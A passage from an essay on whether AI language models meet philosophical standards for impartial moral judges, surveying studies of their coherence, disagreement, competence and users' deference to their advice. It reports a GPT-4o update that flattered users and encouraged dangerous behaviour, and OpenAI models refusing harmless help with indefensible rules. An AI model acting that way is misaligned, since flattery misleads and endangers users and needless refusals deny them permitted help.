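The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test, while a model without the later training that turns it into an assistant scored 10 per cent. The researchers made only 20 comparisons for each statement, so chance may account for some of the shortfall. Models were more coherent about topics close to those in their later training. Lazar suspects that this training gives them a settled character that does not extend to unfamiliar questions, but his group has not yet tested this.

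This kind of coherence goes beyond what Firth required. Lazar values it because it makes a model's judgments in new cases easier to predict. Predictability is useful even if the judgments are wrong, so it is not evidence that they are right.

Models also disagree with each other. When van Nuenen had his four models sort the relationship posts into 70 categories, all four chose the same category for only 17.8 per cent of posts. In one post, a 19-year-old woman says her boyfriend insists on spending every weekend with his family, although large groups make her severely anxious. One model classified this as a violation of her boundaries, while the others chose more neutral labels, such as family conflict. Some disagreement is to be expected with so many overlapping categories, and choosing a label is not the same as making a moral judgment. But van Nuenen also cites earlier work in which he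 and Pratik Sachdeva found little agreement between models' judgments of everyday dilemmas, although each model was consistent with itself. Firth's account faces a similar difficulty, because two observers might each be consistent and still react differently.

### Testing for reasonableness and competence

Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop comparing models with a supposed moral truth, except in extreme cases. They draw on Rawls's later view that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions. On their account, a reasonable agent has four marks:

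1. Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
2. It can justify them with adequate reasons.
3. It treats morally similar situations consistently.
4. The mistakes it makes are reasonable ones.

The second mark requires that the stated reasons be the ones that led to the verdict. None of the 69 papers tested this. The requirement matters because a model that can argue fluently for either division of the house might give whichever reasons suit the answer it has already reached.

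The first mark still refers to verdicts, though it requires much less than agreement with an answer key. Someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and in Pericles' Athens a defence of slavery would have been acceptable. Snoswell and colleagues can accept this more easily than Rawls could in 1951, because they mainly want agents that people with different moral views can predict and cooperate with. Such an agent might satisfy the siblings if they only wanted to end their quarrel, but it would not necessarily tell them what is fair.

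A 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities sets a more demanding goal for models than giving appropriate answers. According to UAB Reporter, the paper calls giving such answers *moral performance*, and giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations *moral competence*. A model may perform well because it has learned from the published test questions and commentary on them. The researchers therefore recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child.

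They also recommend changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps her surprise party secret, so a competent judge should respond to that change but not to moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. This method tests how a judge reaches her answers, so it comes closer to checking for the traits Rawls lists than comparing verdicts does. But researchers must first decide which details are relevant, and for disputed ones, such as physical contact in a killing, they face the calibration problem.

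Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, does not believe current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar thinks current models are much closer to it than most people believe. The two may disagree partly because Lazar mostly discusses how well models analyse cases, while May wants evidence of what produces the analysis.

This evidence may be unnecessary, but only for users who actually check a model's reasoning for themselves. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that the validity of moral reasoning does not depend on who or what produced it. A good argument for selling the house and sharing the money is just as good if it comes from a program that understands nothing. In the paper's own tests, open models varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible interpretation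 instead of deducing a conclusion.

### Advice that people prefer

Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu report in *Crocodile Tears* that people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

This is good evidence that people perceive the model as an expert, but only weak evidence that it is one. Raters may respond to an answer's length and style, which is why Lazar distrusts their preferences. Raters in Kilov and colleagues' study did not prefer philosophers' answers to lay people's. Philosophers may be no better at moral judgment, or lay raters may be unable to tell when they are, and comparing the popularity of advice cannot show which.

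Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied what makes people follow moral advice from AI. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 participants read advice GPT-4o had written in favour of either the selfish or the generous choice. Some of them believed it came from a philosopher. The advice moved people's judgments towards the choice it favoured, and the supposed author made no difference to this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

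In the second study, 490 participants first asked an AI advisor about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, it told one participant whose teammates were not doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance. The participants who got useless advice rated the advisor very poorly, but when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a moral dilemma, they changed their minds about as much as participants who had received good advice from the start.

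The participants in this study had clear evidence about their advisor's quality but apparently ignored it when they revised their judgments. If users of real systems do the same, they will not trust an advisor more just because it meets Firth's or Rawls's conditions.

The third study tested whether people were responding to the advisor's reasons instead. Among 663 participants, a recommendation to choose selfishly was about as persuasive with no reasons as with good ones. Absurd reasons, such as the risk of hurting a sentient laptop's feelings, made people less likely to choose selfishly. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough.

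However, the evidence for deference is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The version without reasons restated the dilemma, including the fact that the laptop would sell for more online. That fact is the main reason for the selfish choice, so the recommendation may have persuaded some people by drawing attention to it. The stakes were also small, and people might check advice about a parent's house more carefully.

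### Whether a model has a stake

Some writers expect AI advisors to be more impartial than people because the advisors are detached and free of personal prejudice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this view and its critics. A model has no grudge against the son. It also will not inherit the house or rent a flat from the daughter, so it seems to satisfy Rawls's ban on personal gain more completely than any human judge could.

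But training can make a model favour one side without giving it anything to gain. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and encouraged dangerous behaviour. A model that tends to side with "whoever is talking to me" is not disinterested in Firth's sense, even though it gains nothing, because that tendency cannot be described without the word "me".

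Training can also make a model favour people in authority. Lazar's group asked models to help users get around rules, including unjust, absurd or illegitimate ones, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused almost as often when the rule was indefensible as when it was good. Grok, from xAI, helped almost regardless of the rule, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between good and bad rules. Lazar blames the models' later training, since he thinks they can recognize a bad rule.

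Other leanings resemble differences of temperament. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how wrong 21 models and a representative sample of Americans rated various minor and serious offences. The models were generally harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and offences against purity. More capable models were further from the human average. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, which suggests that each company's training methods shape its models' moral views, but Kirgis could not establish the cause. *MOREBENCH* also found that models reasoned better within some moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, than within others, and suggests that common training methods might explain this.

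These leanings do not violate Firth's condition, because one can state a preference for fairness over loyalty without naming anybody. They are not obviously errors either. Someone who thinks loyalty makes human judges partial might welcome a model that gives loyalty less weight than most people do. A critic could answer that an impartial judge can recognize the value of loyalty between other people, and that the model just reflects its developers' outlook. The model's distance from average opinion cannot settle this dispute, because average opinion may be wrong.

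Developers' moral judgments have a large influence on their models. *Governing AI through character* notes that Anthropic's judgments enter early, when it chooses the principles, labels and thresholds for training Claude. A human judge's upbringing also shapes her before she hears a case, but it does not usually give millions of other judges the same leanings. However, developers can test a model for a particular leaning and retrain it, which is seldom possible with a human judge.

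### Describing an interest and sympathizing with it

A language model cannot know the siblings' interests from experience, as Rawls would have preferred, because it has never nursed a parent or brought up a child. But it has learned from what many people have written about both, and can probably describe the daughter's six years in more detail than a family friend who has never cared for anyone.

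There is a good case for accepting such descriptions as a substitute. Rawls asked for sympathetic knowledge because he thought fair decisions depend on it, so anything that leads to equally fair decisions should be acceptable. If Campbell is right that knowledge can replace vivid imagination in someone who already cares, a model with accurate knowledge might need only training to give people's interests due weight.

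But a model may recognize an interest without giving it due weight. The models in Van Nuenen's study often identified mistreatment without recommending that the user do anything about it. Hubbard and colleagues found another mismatch when they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek V3 in April 2025. In one problem, the head of a company can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution, but not both. People find a tragic choice like this harder than one between a higher salary and a shorter commute, because either option sacrifices something they consider sacred. Overall, the models rated the two kinds of choice as about equally hard, and they were more certain than people when making the tragic ones. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, however, followed the human pattern in 13 of 15 trials, while Claude's did so in only one.

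Hubbard and colleagues believe that AI models can detect moral issues but cannot feel sympathy. Their results do not prove this, since a person who felt the loss strongly might still decide quickly. But the results suggest that a model's statement that a choice is difficult is not a reliable guide to how it makes the choice.

How much it matters whether a model has feelings depends partly on the theory. Firth's observer must have a reaction of its own, which cannot simply be a belief about what is right. A model that only predicts how people would feel does not meet this description, although it might help someone work out how an ideal observer would react. Lazar raises the possibility that a model's moral judgments depend on internal states that work like emotions, which would make the contrast between describing reactions and having them less sharp. On the tracking reading, a model without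 feelings could still be a good judge if its answers were reliable.

Part of Rawls's requirement can be tested directly. The daughter can read a model's description of her six years and say whether it is accurate, and the son can do the same for his life in rented rooms. Researchers could run this test with many carers and parents without assuming anything about who deserves a house. The test would not show whether the model appraises each interest as carefully as if it were its own, because the daughter and the son may both find its descriptions accurate and still disagree about the weight it gave their interests.
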